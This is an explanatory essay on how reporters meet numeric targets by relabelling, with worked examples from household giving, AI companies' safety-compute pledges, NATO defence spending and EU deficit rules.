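# Creative accounting against numeric targets, and what it predicts for AI safety pledges

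## How a numeric commitment works and how it can be met on paper

A numeric commitment is a public promise to reach a stated number, usually a share of some larger total. Governments make such promises about defence (NATO's 2% of GDP), budget deficits and research. Banks publish the green share of their lending. The best-known case in AI is OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its compute (the processing capacity of its AI chips) to safety work. Creative accounting means changing the reported figure without changing what it measures, and much of it is legal.

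A reporter with a target to meet can make a real response by changing what it does or buys. It can relabel, moving existing spending into the counted category and carrying on as before. Or it can miss the target. Many reporters do some of each, and outsiders can't tell a real response from relabelling without the definitions behind the headline figure.

### The parts of a commitment

The Marlows, an invented household, earn £100,000 a year before tax and give £4,000 of it to charity. They announce to their friends that from now on they will give 10% of their income every year, which leaves them £6,000 short.

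The numerator is the money that counts as giving, and the denominator is the income the Marlows divide it by. The perimeter is the rule on whose money is counted, such as whether to include the daughter who has moved out. The period is the calendar year. A baseline, the starting level for measuring change, matters only when the promise is about growth. If the Marlows had promised to double their giving, they could have chosen as their baseline a bad year in which they gave £1,000, and their present £4,000 would already have been twice the £2,000 they needed.

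Mrs Marlow, who keeps the spreadsheet, is the reporter. The Marlows have not appointed a verifier, who would be someone outside the family able to check the spreadsheet against bank statements and charities' receipts. The penalty for falling short is some teasing at dinner. When they made the promise, they fixed the number and the period, left "income" and "charity" loosely defined, and never discussed the rest.

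### Reaching 10% on paper

The easiest way to meet the target on paper is to relabel existing spending. The Marlows already send £2,000 a year to an elderly aunt and spend £1,000 on raffle tickets and charity dinners. If they count all of this as charity, their reported share rises from 4% to 7%, but nobody receives any more money.

The Marlows could also count their daughter's giving. She earns £30,000 and gives £3,000 to an animal shelter. Adding her gifts to the family total, on top of the aunt and the raffle tickets, brings the Marlows to exactly 10%. Adding her salary to the denominator as well would lower the figure to 7.7%, so they leave it out. Governments similarly move activity to bodies or budgets that a rule does not cover. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, review studies of American states with legal limits on borrowing or spending. States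 with debt limits borrowed through instruments, public authorities and local governments that the limits did not cover. States with constitutional limits on spending moved expenditure from the current budget to the investment budget, which the limits did not cover.

Shrinking the denominator takes even less effort. If "income" means what remains after tax, mortgage payments and pension contributions, the Marlows' income is £40,000, and the £4,000 they always gave is 10% of it.

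The family could also shift dates, paying next year's £4,000 in late December and reporting 8% for this year. Having already made next year's gifts, they would have to bring forward those of two further years to report 8% again.

The last device is to count promises as spending. The Marlows sign an agreement to give a hospital £600 a year for ten years and enter the whole £6,000 now. The spreadsheet shows 10%, but they pay out £4,600 in cash this year.

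When the target is a ceiling, as with a budget deficit, the same devices run in reverse, and the reporter tries to keep promises out of the count. *Disappearing Deficits* (2012), an article by an International Monetary Fund staff member, describes governments that took over a company's pension scheme and counted its assets at once as revenue, but did not count the duty to pay the pensions as a liability. Other governments had a private company build a road or a hospital and agreed to pay for it over 20 or 30 years, which amounts to buying on instalments without recording the debt. In each case the deficit falls at first and rises later, so the government only delays the pain and may make it worse. Irwin's *Accounting Devices and Fiscal Illusions* (2012), a fuller survey, lists pension takeovers in Argentina and Hungary, and sales of American government property that the government then leased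 back.

### Lawful reclassification, misreporting and fraud

Some of these devices are much worse than others. Suppose the Marlows write under their figure "share of income after tax, mortgage and pension". Their friends may disapprove, but this is lawful reclassification, because the statement is true and nobody had defined income. Suppose instead that the promise had specified gifts to registered charities, and Mrs Marlow counted money given to the aunt. That would be misreporting, whether from carelessness or optimism, because the figure would no longer fit the promise's definition. If she forges a receipt from the hospital, it is fraud, because she knows the figure is false and wants others to believe it.

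Classification rules are hard to enforce when they depend on somebody's intentions. Von Hagen and Wolff give the example of a government that puts money into a company it owns. If the government expects a market return, the payment is an investment and stays out of the deficit. If the money covers the company's recurring losses, it is ordinary spending and counts toward the deficit. The cash transfer looks the same in both cases, and they judge that it is very difficult in practice to check which one took place.

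The remedies differ too. An auditor with access to records can catch the forged receipt and probably the arrangement with the aunt. With "income after mortgage", an auditor can only confirm that the arithmetic is right. Only a tighter definition, written before the reporter starts counting, helps there.

### What AI companies do with compute

An AI company's safety share is its safety compute divided by some stated total. It has the same parts, measured in chip-hours instead of pounds. The company uses those hours in several ways. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge quantities of data until the model performs well. Experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas before committing to a big one. Serving customers, which the industry calls inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. Monitoring means running further software, often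 other AI models, to watch for misuse by customers or misbehaviour by the model. Some chips also sit idle, as spares or as new machines not yet in use.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. Epoch AI also compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that the final training runs, which produce the released models, took only a small part of research compute at all three. Monitoring can also take a lot of compute. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That overhead is a running cost and is unrelated to the company's 2023 promise, which also used the figure 20%.

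Capabilities research makes AI models more able, for instance through better training methods or better data. Safety research aims to make them less dangerous, for instance by testing whether a model deceives its overseers, trying to read its internal workings, or looking for ways to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a company divides its chips, treats them as separate activities, one that advances the frontier and one that builds knowledge that lowers later hazard. Real projects are harder to separate. Epoch AI notes that the techniques used in post-training, the stage after the main training run, can improve a model's reasoning or stop it from answering malicious requests. Training a model to follow instructions plausibly does some of both, which makes it dual-purpose work.

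A company's reported safety share depends on how it classifies dual-purpose work, which improves both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count such work as capabilities work, but admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. A company could as easily adopt the opposite convention. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute: 25 for customers, 60 for pure capabilities research, 10 for dual-purpose work and 5 for pure safety research. The same allocation gives a safety share of 5% if dual-purpose work counts as capabilities work and 15% if it counts as safety work. As a share of research compute alone, which leaves out the compute for customers, the figures are 6.7% and 20%.

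It is also unclear which chips count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of what they use. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. If companies pledge a share of "our compute", those chips could be counted by the owner, the renter, both or neither.

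The period a percentage pledge is based on matters more when spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company with that growth pledged a fifth of its 2023 total and kept the pledge in full, it would be setting aside less than 1% of what it spent in the 2026 quarter.

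### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the trouble with targets, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

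Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The paper, republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), starts from the trouble the British authorities had in running their new approach to monetary policy in 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to break down when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a retrospective reposted by a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

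Goodhart's original remark was about forecasting. When authorities start to steer by a number, people change their behaviour and the old pattern breaks down, even if nobody cheats. Goodhart's retrospective adds a problem closer to creative accounting. Authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may look away when the regulated party manipulates the result. A verifier that shares the credit for success therefore provides a weak check.

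Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed a similar law around the same time. He held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Both effects appeared when officials judged police departments by the proportion of crimes they solved. Some officers corrupted the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved the case. The justice process was distorted too, as some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, perhaps including ones they had not committed. Campbell's cases also suggest that outside evaluation may help. In a Texas school experiment that paid contractors according to pupils' test gains, the contractors taught the answers to the test, and an outside evaluator found out.

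### A small model of the three responses

Goodhart and Campbell explain why a target attracts manipulation, but they do not predict how much of a given gap a reporter will close by manipulating, how much by real change, and how much it will leave open. A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate that split.

A reporter is G percentage points short of its target. Each point of real change costs a, and each point it misses by costs p in fines, embarrassment or lost business. Relabelling r points costs b·r²/2. This cost grows with the square of r because the first points are easy to relabel (most budgets contain something that plausibly belongs in the category), while each further point needs a more strained argument and carries more risk of exposure. The marginal cost of relabelling is b·r.

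The reporter wants to deal with the gap at the lowest cost. Each point it doesn't relabel costs a to close by real change or p to miss. It therefore relabels until the cost of relabeling the next point, b·r, reaches the smaller of a and p, or until no gap is left. It closes any remaining gap by real change if a is below p, and leaves it open if p is below a.

Let G = 14, a = 3 and b = 0.5. With a high penalty of p = 5, the reporter relabels until 0.5·r = 3, which gives 6 points, and achieves the other 8 through real change. The relabelling costs 9 and the real change costs 24, for a total of 33. Closing the whole gap through real change would cost 42. With p = 1, the reporter relabels only 2 points and misses the target by 12. The table shows some variations, all with a = 3.

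| Gap (G) | Penalty per point (p) | Cost of relabelling (b) | Relabelled | Real | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

At the high penalty, relabelling alone closes any gap of up to 6 points. Weak penalties lead to missed targets. Raising the cost of relabelling, which in practice means tighter definitions and better verifiers, produces more real change, but only where the penalty exceeds the cost of that change. In the last row, stricter checking only turns one relabelled point into one more missed point, so the public gets a more accurate figure but no extra spending.

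Many real penalties apply in full at a threshold, a jump that economists call a notch, so a reporter that just misses pays as much as one that falls far short. If a flat fine of 20 replaces the per-point penalty, a reporter 5 points short closes the gap on paper for 6.25. A reporter 14 points short would have to spend 33 to reach the threshold, so it pays the fine and changes nothing. Reporters with gaps under about 9.7 points all land exactly on the threshold, which economists call bunching.

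Milesi-Ferretti's *Good, Bad or Ugly?* (2000) models governments under budget rules that bind "measured" figures, which can differ from the "true" ones. The chance of exposure depends on how much creative accounting a government does and how transparent its budget is. As von Hagen and Wolff summarise the results, governments do less creative accounting when exposure would hurt them more, and more when the rule is harder to obey, as in a recession. The model also gives a reason not to maximise transparency. Past a certain point, more transparency stops a government from letting its deficit widen in a slump, which is often what the economy needs, so some room for creative accounting can be useful. This argument applies better to deficits than to minimum spending pledges, where a shortfall is seldom useful even in a bad year.

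Von Hagen and Wolff's review also cites a study of 47 American states by Bohn and Inman. The study found that balanced-budget requirements significantly improved a state's main budget balance only when they were written into the constitution and enforced by a state supreme court whose judges were independently elected rather than politically appointed. Such a court probably makes relabelling riskier and also raises the penalty for missing the target, so the finding does not show which of the two effects improved the balance.

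## NATO's 2% of GDP for defence

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each member should spend 2% of GDP on defence, but the alliance has no court that could enforce this target. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the members' leaders turned the guideline into a pledge at a summit in Wales and added that at least 20% of defence spending should go on major equipment and related research. But they promised only to "aim to move towards" the 2% within a decade. Janes' *NATO leaders agree to invest 5% of GDP on defence and security* (2025) notes that a country that raised its share by any amount had technically kept its word.

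Three members met the 2% target in 2014 and seven did in 2022, according to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), a briefing from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2023, the second year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, NATO leaders made 2% a permanent minimum. At The Hague in June 2025, they replaced it with a target of 5% by 2035.

### What counts as defence

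NATO (2026) defines defence expenditure as payments that a national government makes specifically for the needs of its own armed forces, other members' forces or the alliance as a whole. Regional and local spending does not count. NATO takes GDP figures from bodies such as the European Commission and the OECD, but each member's defence ministry reports its own spending, so any creative accounting happens in the spending figures.

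| Item | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pay, equipment and operations of the armed forces | Yes |
| Pensions of retired soldiers and civilian defence staff | Yes |
| Police, coast guards, interior ministry troops | In proportion to the forces that have military training and equipment, can serve under direct military command, and could realistically deploy abroad |
| War stockpiles | Yes, for finished equipment and supplies that the forces use directly |
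| Peacekeeping and humanitarian operations | Yes, whichever ministry pays |
| Mixed services such as airfields and weather forecasting | The military part, if the government can account for it or estimate it |
| Research and development | Yes, including projects that fail |
| Aid to another member | Yes, for the donor |
| Aid to a partner country such as Ukraine | Only through approved NATO trust funds |
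| Civil defence, war damage payments | No |

The row on police and coast guards leaves the most to judgement. If a hypothetical coast guard has 10,000 staff and 2,000 of them pass all the tests, the government may count a fifth of the coast guard's budget. The government itself decides whether those 2,000 "can, realistically" deploy abroad.

The rule on counting aid to Ukraine has become unclear. NATO excludes direct military aid to partner countries from defence spending. But Janes reports that in the Hague declaration, the leaders said they would include direct contributions to Ukraine's defence and its arms industry when calculating their spending. A finance minister can therefore cite a NATO text to justify either counting or excluding a shipment of shells.

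NATO's rules let members count pensions in full, although pensions buy no current fighting strength. Pestrin (2025), in *NATO's 5% Target*, found that nine of 12 European members that report pension costs spend at least a third of their personnel money on people who no longer serve. Without pensions, France's 2% would fall by about 0.3 percentage points.

### Italy's extra €14 billion

Italy spent 1.5% of GDP on defence in 2024 and promised 2% for 2025. In October 2025 its defence ministry published a budget of €31.3 billion, 7.2% more than the year before. Kington (2025), in *Italy unveils €31 billion defense budget with NATO target in mind*, reported that in the same document the ministry reached €45.3 billion, or 2.01% of GDP, by adding pensions, parts of the Carabinieri (a police force with military status) and other budgets.

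Some of the €14 billion difference was ordinary conversion from an Italian definition to NATO's rather than relabelling. Cottarelli and Olmastroni (2025) explain in *La spesa militare sale del 38,5% nel 2025* that Italy had always added military pensions to its NATO figure and left out most of the Carabinieri, who mainly do police work. In 2025 the ministry added two lines, one for budgets to which it had given "a more military focus" and one for military mobility projects, but it published no amounts for either.

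The size of the relabelling has to be estimated from other sources. In November 2024 Defence Minister Guido Crosetto said the coming budget would bring Italy to 1.57% of GDP by NATO's definition. Italian GDP was about €2,250 billion, so 1.57% is about €35.4 billion, which leaves roughly €10 billion of the 2% unexplained. Cottarelli and Olmastroni attribute about 0.1 percentage points of the 0.5-point rise to real extra spending and 0.4 to reclassification.

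Crosetto told parliament in July 2025 that Italy had reached 2% by "increasing the military focus" of the tax police, the coast guard, and space and cyber defence, which it had not counted before. He added that other countries already did the same. Cottarelli objected that this could mean two things. The tax police may now train and equip themselves more like soldiers, in which case Italy has more defence than before. Or the ministry may have only recognised that they were already fairly military, in which case Italy is no safer than in 2024 and the ministry should also have raised its figures for earlier years, which it did not do.

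That last point seems to me the strongest in the exchange.

If other members do count their coast guards, Crosetto has a fair case that Italy's old figures were too low. But restating 2024 on the new basis would have shown a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in 2025 instead of the headline increase. NATO did not ask for a restatement. A NATO official told Defense News (2025) that Italy's figures were consistent with the definition and that other members used the same approach. When asked for a breakdown, the official referred Defense News to the Italian authorities.

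Osservatorio CPI's *Maggiori spese NATO dell'Italia e riclassificazioni* (2026), a follow-up from the budget observatory that Cottarelli directs, compared NATO's next data release with the earlier one. In the autumn data, 62% of Italy's increase was in the category "other", which covers ammunition, fuel, maintenance and anything that fits nowhere else. In the March data that share was 38%, and personnel, which had barely changed in the earlier release, made up 35%. Italy's reported troop numbers had risen from 173,000 to 198,000 in a year. Neither the budget law nor the ministry's three-year plan provided for 25,000 more soldiers, so these were probably people already working in services that Italy had not counted before. Headcount is a useful check on reclassified spending, which can otherwise go unnoticed, because real recruitment on that scale would be noticed.

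*How much (and how) NATO spends on defense* (Martinelli, 2026) lists the items Italy reclassified as defence spending, including the national cybersecurity agency, space projects, "dual use" transport projects and portions of the Carabinieri, tax police and coast guard. It also points to an earlier jump of more than €5 billion between 2019 and 2020 that matched nothing in the ministries' budgets, and estimates that about €15 billion of Italy's current figure is a product of accounting. Martinelli is a critic, and the estimate depends on treating the whole 2020 jump as artificial.

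### Britain and Spain

Britain had reached 2% in a similar way ten years earlier. In 2015 its government expanded the figure it reported to NATO to include war pensions, contributions to UN peacekeeping and the pensions of retired civilian defence staff, among other things. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded the following year that Britain would have missed the target without these changes, and that NATO's guidelines allowed them. Peacekeeping and civilian pensions are both on NATO's list, so Britain had arguably been reporting too little before, but it started counting them in the year it needed them to reach the target.

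Spain has mostly chosen to miss the new target openly. Days before the Hague summit, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced that Spain would spend 2.1% of GDP, because its military experts had calculated that this would pay for all the forces NATO had asked of it. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, replied that NATO was "absolutely convinced" Spain would need 3.5%. According to Janes, Donald Trump threatened to double tariffs on Spain, although the EU negotiates tariffs for all its members together. A year later, Spain was still refusing to go above 2.1%, according to Reuters' *NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026).

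Sánchez and Rutte disagree about how much money it takes to produce a given force. NATO keeps each country's list of required forces secret, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Voters and allies know where Spain stands, which is harder to say of Italy.

### Checking NATO's figures against COFOG

European governments also report defence spending under COFOG, the UN's classification of government spending by purpose. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects these figures and has the power to check the accounts behind them. The COFOG figures need not match NATO's because the two sets measure slightly different things, as Marinheiro and Leal explain in *How much is actually spent on defence?*, a paper for Portugal's fiscal council.

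NATO counts military pensions as defence spending, while COFOG classifies them as social protection. NATO can also count some police and coast guard spending, but it leaves out civil defence, which COFOG includes. NATO records equipment spending when the country pays, and COFOG records it when the equipment is delivered. If a country orders €6 billion of tanks, pays €2 billion a year for three years and receives them all in the third, NATO records €2 billion each year and COFOG records the full €6 billion in the third.

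A gap between the two figures proves nothing by itself, but how it changes over time can help identify the cause. A gap due to advance payments should close when the equipment is delivered. Pensions produce a steady gap. Relabelling would produce a gap that appears suddenly, in a year with no matching surge in orders, and then persists.

Poland had the largest gap in 2023, reporting 3.3% of GDP to NATO and 2.1% under COFOG. It was rearming fast, so advance payments are a plausible cause, and its COFOG figure should eventually catch up. Portugal's NATO figure has averaged about 0.5 percentage points above its COFOG figure since 2014, and provisional data for 2024 and 2025 show the gap widening. Marinheiro and Leal do not accuse anyone of relabelling. The check is also slow, because COFOG data for most countries stopped at 2023 when they published in November 2025.

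In June 2025 Janes applied one definition to every member's authorised budget and found 11 countries below 2%, with an average of 1.5%. By that autumn NATO estimated that every member with armed forces was spending at least 2%. Some governments added money during the year, so relabelling cannot explain the whole difference.

### The 5% pledge

The Hague pledge commits NATO members to spend at least 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035, using NATO's existing definition of defence spending. They may count up to another 1.5% of GDP spent on wider security, which includes protecting infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the arms industry.

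The wider 1.5% part of the pledge is much looser than the 3.5% part. The leaders provided no definitions, list of eligible categories, oversight or reporting standard for it (Atlantic Council, *NATO's spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting*, 2025). Perot (2025), at a Brussels university's security centre, calls it essentially an exercise in creative accounting, meant to reach a symbolic 5% that Trump could present as a win. The required annual plans apparently cover only the 3.5%.

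The declaration also leaves unclear who made the promise. NATO leaders usually write "we" in their declarations, but the English text of this one uses "Allies commit", which could mean only some of them. The French text uses "les Alliés", meaning all of them. Perot thinks the ambiguity was deliberate, and it allows both Rutte and Sánchez to be right.

*The Italian job* (2025), a Reuters feature published by Baird Maritime, reported that Italian officials were considering counting ports, shipyards and a long-planned bridge between Sicily and the mainland toward the 1.5%. The bridge would cost about €13.5 billion, or 0.6% of one year's GDP. Italy also plans to spend €206 billion on railways and €162 billion on roads over the coming years. If all the rail and road spending qualified, it would cover the 1.5% for almost eleven years without one new project. A NATO official was encouraging, and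 told Reuters that the alliance needs roads, rail and ports as well as tanks. That is true, since armoured vehicles rely on bridges. The Atlantic Council article sensibly proposes that a government could count the cost of strengthening a bridge to carry tanks, but not the whole cost of a new high-speed railway.

By July 2026 Italy was ready to announce core and wider defence spending of 2.8% of GDP for the year, about 0.71 points more than in 2025. Reuters reported that most of the increase would come from domestic security, such as police duties. NATO's tables support this, listing Italy's core spending at €48.3 billion for 2026, only about €1 billion more than the revised figure for 2025. *Buried in Italy’s budget, officials see Rome meeting NATO spending target* (Kington, 2026) reports that officials claimed in November to have reached 2.8%, though the numbers do not appear in the defence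 budget. Meanwhile the cabinet had halved the extra defence money it planned for 2028, from 0.6% of GDP to 0.3%, according to Xinhua's *Italy scales back planned defense spending increase for 2028* (2026).

### What NATO's own review found

In March 2026 Rutte announced that in 2025, for the first time, every member had met the 2% target. By July NATO had replaced the governments' plans with data on what they had actually spent, which showed that some members had missed it. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, puts Czechia at 1.86%, Slovenia at 1.57% and Albania at 1.48%.

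The new Slovenian government (2026) admitted that the country had missed its announced target. The Czech case was closer to an argument over definitions. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš said that his predecessors had reported 2.01% and that NATO had recognised 1.85%, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target* (2026). The former prime minister insisted that the country had met the target, and the former defence minister called Babiš a liar. At the July summit in Ankara, Babiš promised 36 billion crowns more for defence the following year, according to the Czech government's *Prime Minister Babiš at the NATO Summit* (2026). If the money arrives, closer checking will have led to a real increase in defence spending.

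NATO officials were considering a penalty for Albania, which was due to host the next summit. Murray (2026), in *Albania NATO summit hangs in balance as US slams security 'free riders'*, reported that they left Albania's hosting out of the draft declaration to put pressure on its government. After the Ankara summit, ICDS still expected Albania to host the next one.

Of the 28 members that reached 2% in 2025, ICDS counts 12 that only just did. Such bunching is expected at a threshold, but it doesn't show whether they used creative accounting, because a government that cared about little but the target would also stop raising real defence spending at 2%.

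### How much of the rise was real

Much of the increase in defence spending was real. European members and Canada spent 1.4% of their combined GDP on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025, and their spending more than doubled after inflation. CSIS finds growth of 33% between 2014 and 2022 and 54% in the following three years. In 2025 alone, spending rose by about $139 billion before inflation. Italy's relabelled €10 billion is about 8% of that increase, which is large for one country but could not have produced the trend.

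The mix of spending also changed. According to CSIS, the average share going to equipment rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025, while the share going to personnel fell from almost 60% to 35%. ICDS expects every member except Norway to meet the 20% guideline for equipment in 2026, and Albania, Luxembourg and Poland to reach 50%.

The equipment guideline also makes padding less attractive, perhaps by accident. It is measured as a share of total defence spending, so adding non-equipment spending to reach the 2% target lowers that share. In the figures NATO published in October 2025, Italy's equipment spending for 2024 was €7.1 billion out of €32.7 billion, or 22%. Adding €10 billion of police salaries and pensions would have cut that to 17%, below the guideline. A government that wants to meet both targets by padding has to relabel some equipment too. Cottarelli and Olmastroni suspect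 that Italy did, since the coast guard has ships and the tax police have vehicles.

This evidence doesn't show that the 2% target caused the spending, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine is an obvious alternative explanation, and spending did grow faster after 2022. Osservatorio CPI found ten members whose real spending grew faster than Italy's in 2025. Finland, Norway, Lithuania and Denmark are close to Russia and had other reasons to rearm. The other six (Canada, Spain, Luxembourg, Belgium, Slovenia and Albania) had all been well below 2%, and most are far from the Russian border. If the target itself has an effect, it should be easiest to see in those six.

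The results in those six countries are mixed. Slovenia and Albania turned out to have missed the target. In Belgium, 0.6 points of the 0.7-point rise went into the vague "other" category, though some of that may have been ammunition and fuel. In Spain and Canada, a little under half of the increase went to equipment, personnel or infrastructure, which is better evidence that the target led governments to buy things.

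Perot suspects that under a different American president NATO would have avoided a new headline percentage and argued instead about the forces each country should provide. Those forces are closer to what the alliance needs. But the lists of brigades and air-defence batteries are secret, which makes them hard to use to embarrass a government, and embarrassment is most of the pressure NATO can put on its members. Anyone can read a table of percentages and ask why their country is at the bottom. A senior NATO official used the figures this way in July 2026, telling Reuters that countries which "keep on bumping along at 2%" were not on a credible path to 3.5%.

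## The European Union's 3% deficit limit

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 caps an EU government's annual deficit at 3% of GDP and its debt at 60%, although a country with a higher debt can pass if the ratio is falling towards 60% at a "satisfactory" pace. Countries had to meet these conditions to adopt the euro, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 kept the limits in force afterwards. A government that hides a deficit still has to borrow the money, which usually adds to its debt, whereas padding a defence budget may leave no trace outside the defence figures.

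The limits exist because countries that share a currency also share part of the cost of one another's borrowing. Heavy borrowing puts pressure on the central bank to let prices rise, which raises costs for everyone who uses the currency. In practice, the 3% deficit limit mattered far more than the 60% debt limit. Von Hagen and Wolff observe that breaching the deficit limit damaged a government's reputation, while breaching the debt limit did not. Governments therefore had a reason to move borrowing out of the deficit figure and into the debt figure.

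### Debt that the deficit does not explain

If a government borrows only to cover its deficits, its debt rises each year by exactly the deficit. Usually the two differ a little, and the difference is the stock-flow adjustment:

*stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit*

A hypothetical country has a GDP of €200 billion. Over one year its debt grows from €120 billion to €129 billion, but the government reports a deficit of only €5 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. The remaining €4 billion is the stock-flow adjustment. The finance ministry correctly says that €1 billion of this is borrowed money it still has in the bank. The other €3 billion went to the state railway in return for new shares, and it stays out of the deficit because it is counted as an investment. But if that payment only covers the railway's yearly losses, the deficit is really €8 billion, or 4% of GDP, and the adjustment is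 only the €1 billion in the bank.

Many adjustments are legitimate. EU statisticians record debt at face value, so a government that covers a €90 deficit by selling a bond it must later repay at €110 adds €110 to its debt. The €20 difference disappears over the life of the bond as the interest is added to the deficit. To find gaps that did not cancel out, von Hagen and Wolff added up each country's deficits from 1980 (later for some countries) to 2003 and compared the total with its debt. Greece owed 43 percentage points of GDP more than its deficits implied, Germany 15 and Britain 1. Finland had the largest gap, at 64 points, but legitimately, because it had run surpluses and used them to buy financial assets instead of repaying debt.

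Part of Germany's gap came from DM204 billion of debt that the Treuhandanstalt, the agency that held the former East German state companies, had run up outside the federal accounts. When the government took over this debt in 1995, the national statistical office wanted to count it in the deficit as well. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected and Eurostat agreed with him, so German debt rose by more than 6% of GDP with no matching deficit.

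### How governments lowered the figures

The simplest way to reduce a reported deficit is a one-off receipt. A government with a deficit of 4% of GDP can sell office buildings worth 1% and report 3%. The next year the deficit is back at 4%, and there are fewer buildings to sell. *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* (Koen and van den Noord, 2004 draft, published by the OECD in 2005) catalogued such measures in 15 countries between 1993 and 2003. Italy levied a special "Eurotax" in 1997, worth 0.6% of GDP, that it planned to refund later. Greece raised 0.6% of GDP in 2000 by selling investors its future lottery proceeds. Eurostat ruled in 2002 that selling future income of this kind is borrowing. It reclassified several Greek deals, which helped raise the country's reported debt from 99.7% of GDP to 107% within eight months.

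Governments also took over company pensions in return for cash. In 1997 France Télécom paid the French state a lump sum worth 0.5% of GDP to take on part of its pension obligations. Eurostat ruled that the cash counted as revenue in the year it arrived, although many members of the statisticians' committee it consulted objected. Koen and van den Noord quote van Wijk's recollection of one such technically defensible solution: "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it". Belgium did the same with its telephone company, Belgacom, in 2003, and reported a surplus of 0.2% of GDP that would otherwise have been a deficit of 1.7%.

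A government can also lower its reported debt and deficit by moving public bodies out of the government sector. In 1997 Austria turned its motorway agency, ASFINAG, into a company outside the government sector, which cut reported public debt by 3.2% of GDP without any repayment. Germany moved its public hospitals out of the government sector in the same year, which cut its reported deficit by 0.2% of GDP.

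In 2001, Greece used currency swaps to reduce its reported debt. It owed money in dollars and yen, and it arranged with the bank Goldman Sachs to exchange these debts for debts in euros. EU rules valued a swapped debt at the exchange rate in the contract, even if the market rate was different. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government owes $9 billion when a euro buys $0.90, so the debt is worth €10 billion. If the contract sets the rate at $1.00 per euro, the reported debt falls to €9 billion. The bank has in effect lent the government €1 billion, which the government repays through extra payments in later years, but this loan doesn't appear in the debt figures.

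*How Goldman Sachs Helped Greece to Mask its True Debt* (Balzli, 2010) described Greece's swaps with the bank as a legal way around the Maastricht rules that would increase the deficit when they matured. Goldman Sachs said in 2010 that the swaps had reduced Greek debt from 105.3% of GDP to 103.7%. Greece had already joined the euro in January 2001, so the swaps did not get it in.

The stock-flow adjustment reveals some of these devices but not others. The table assumes the government uses any cash it receives to repay debt.

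| Device | Reported deficit | Reported debt | Stock-flow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling buildings | Falls | Falls | None |
| Taking over pensions for a lump sum | Falls now, rises later | Falls now, rises later | None |
| Booking a subsidy as a share purchase | Too low | Rises | Positive |
| Moving an indebted agency off the books | Falls if the agency was losing money | Falls | Negative at first |
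| Currency swap at a false exchange rate | Little change at first | Falls | Negative |

The devices in the first two rows fully pass the check because the cash is real and the debt does fall. Detecting them requires a different record, such as a list of what the state owns and what it has promised to pay.

These devices mattered most in 1997, the year whose deficits decided which countries could join the euro. France reported exactly 3.0% of GDP, and would have reported 3.5% without the France Télécom payment. Italy reported 2.7%, but the devices on Koen and van den Noord's list improved its deficit by 1.4 points, so it would otherwise have been about 4.1%. Both countries probably needed these devices to qualify. But Italy had reported a deficit of 9.5% four years earlier, and most of the fall was real, though lower interest rates helped.

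### A model of the choice

Milesi-Ferretti's model of measured and true deficits, published in its final form in 2004, predicts how governments divide their response to a deficit limit. Von Hagen and Wolff give a simple version, described here without its fixed costs. A government wants its debt to rise by 5% of GDP this year but faces a deficit limit of 3%, which leaves a gap of 2 percentage points. It can actually cut borrowing, openly break the limit, or hide borrowing in the stock-flow adjustment. The cost of each response grows with the square of its size, with weights α for real cuts, β for open breaches and γ for hidden borrowing. γ is higher when exposure is more likely.

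The government divides the gap between a real cut x, an open breach y and hidden borrowing z. The total is smallest when one more point of any of them would raise it by the same amount, so αx = βy = γz, with x + y + z = 2. The gap therefore divides in the ratio 1/α : 1/β : 1/γ.

| Case | Real cut | Open breach | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal to 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| More transparent budget (γ = 4) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
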